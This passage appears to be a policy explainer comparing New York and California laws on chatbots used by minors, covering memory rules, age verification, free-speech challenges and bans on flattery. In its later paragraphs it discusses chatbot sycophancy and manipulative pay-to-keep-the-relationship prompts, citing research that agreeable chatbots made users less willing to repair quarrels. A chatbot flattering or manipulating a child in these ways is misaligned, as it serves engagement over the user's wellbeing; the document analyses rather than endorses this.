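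New York's memory rule could also make a chatbot less safe. If a 16-year-old mentions an eating disorder on Monday and asks for a strict diet on Wednesday, the law appears to forbid the chatbot from using what it learned on Monday, even to protect the teenager. California's exception for safety information avoids this problem.

Age checks may require adults to give up personal information to use an ordinary product. Ambrose would prefer parents to set a "child flag" on a device, which apps could then read. Under California's fairly similar system, firms are to get a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store. This collects less information than an identity check would, but a child using a parent's laptop may still be treated as an adult.

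New York requires firms to offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the firm. Firms must delete the information after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. These rules reduce the loss of privacy but do not eliminate it, and the checks will make mistakes. Ambrose cites a 99.3% success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds for the age-estimation company Yoti. At that rate, seven in 1,000 teenagers would get the adult version. The figure does not show how many adults would have to prove their age after a wrong estimate.

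Free speech challenges may be the most serious legal threat to these laws. Ambrose expects lawsuits against time limits because they restrict access to speech, and bans on certain kinds of replies may be even more vulnerable. New York forbids a chatbot to present an opinion as its own, and a court could see this as regulating what a firm may publish. Supporters can answer that the state is regulating a product's design to protect children, as lawyers have argued in the social media cases. Rules on notifications may be easier to defend because they apply regardless of a message's content. Both laws state that if a court strikes down one part, the rest should remain in force.

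Ambrose also calls chatbot "addiction" a misleading label, and the evidence does not support equating chatbots with cigarettes. But the laws do not depend on that comparison, since a rule against asking a child to pay to save a relationship with a chatbot can be justified even if no child is addicted.

Flattery is harder to define. Ambrose points out that one user might find "please" and "thank you" polite and another sycophantic. In the ABC News report, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California's wording allows ordinary encouragement because it covers only excessive praise. New York bans flattery of any degree, so a firm might stop its chatbot from telling a pupil that a good essay is good.

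Ambrose also objects that people like sycophantic chatbots. That gives firms a reason to make them, but it doesn't show that they are good for children. Cheng and colleagues found that people whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel were less willing to repair the relationship.

Regulators could make the rule more workable by judging a chatbot on many conversations instead of a single compliment, as Cheng and colleagues did when they compared models with human advisers. The New York attorney general, who can write detailed rules, could set such a test. Until then, firms have to guess how much praise is legal, and each wrong guess could cost them $25,000.
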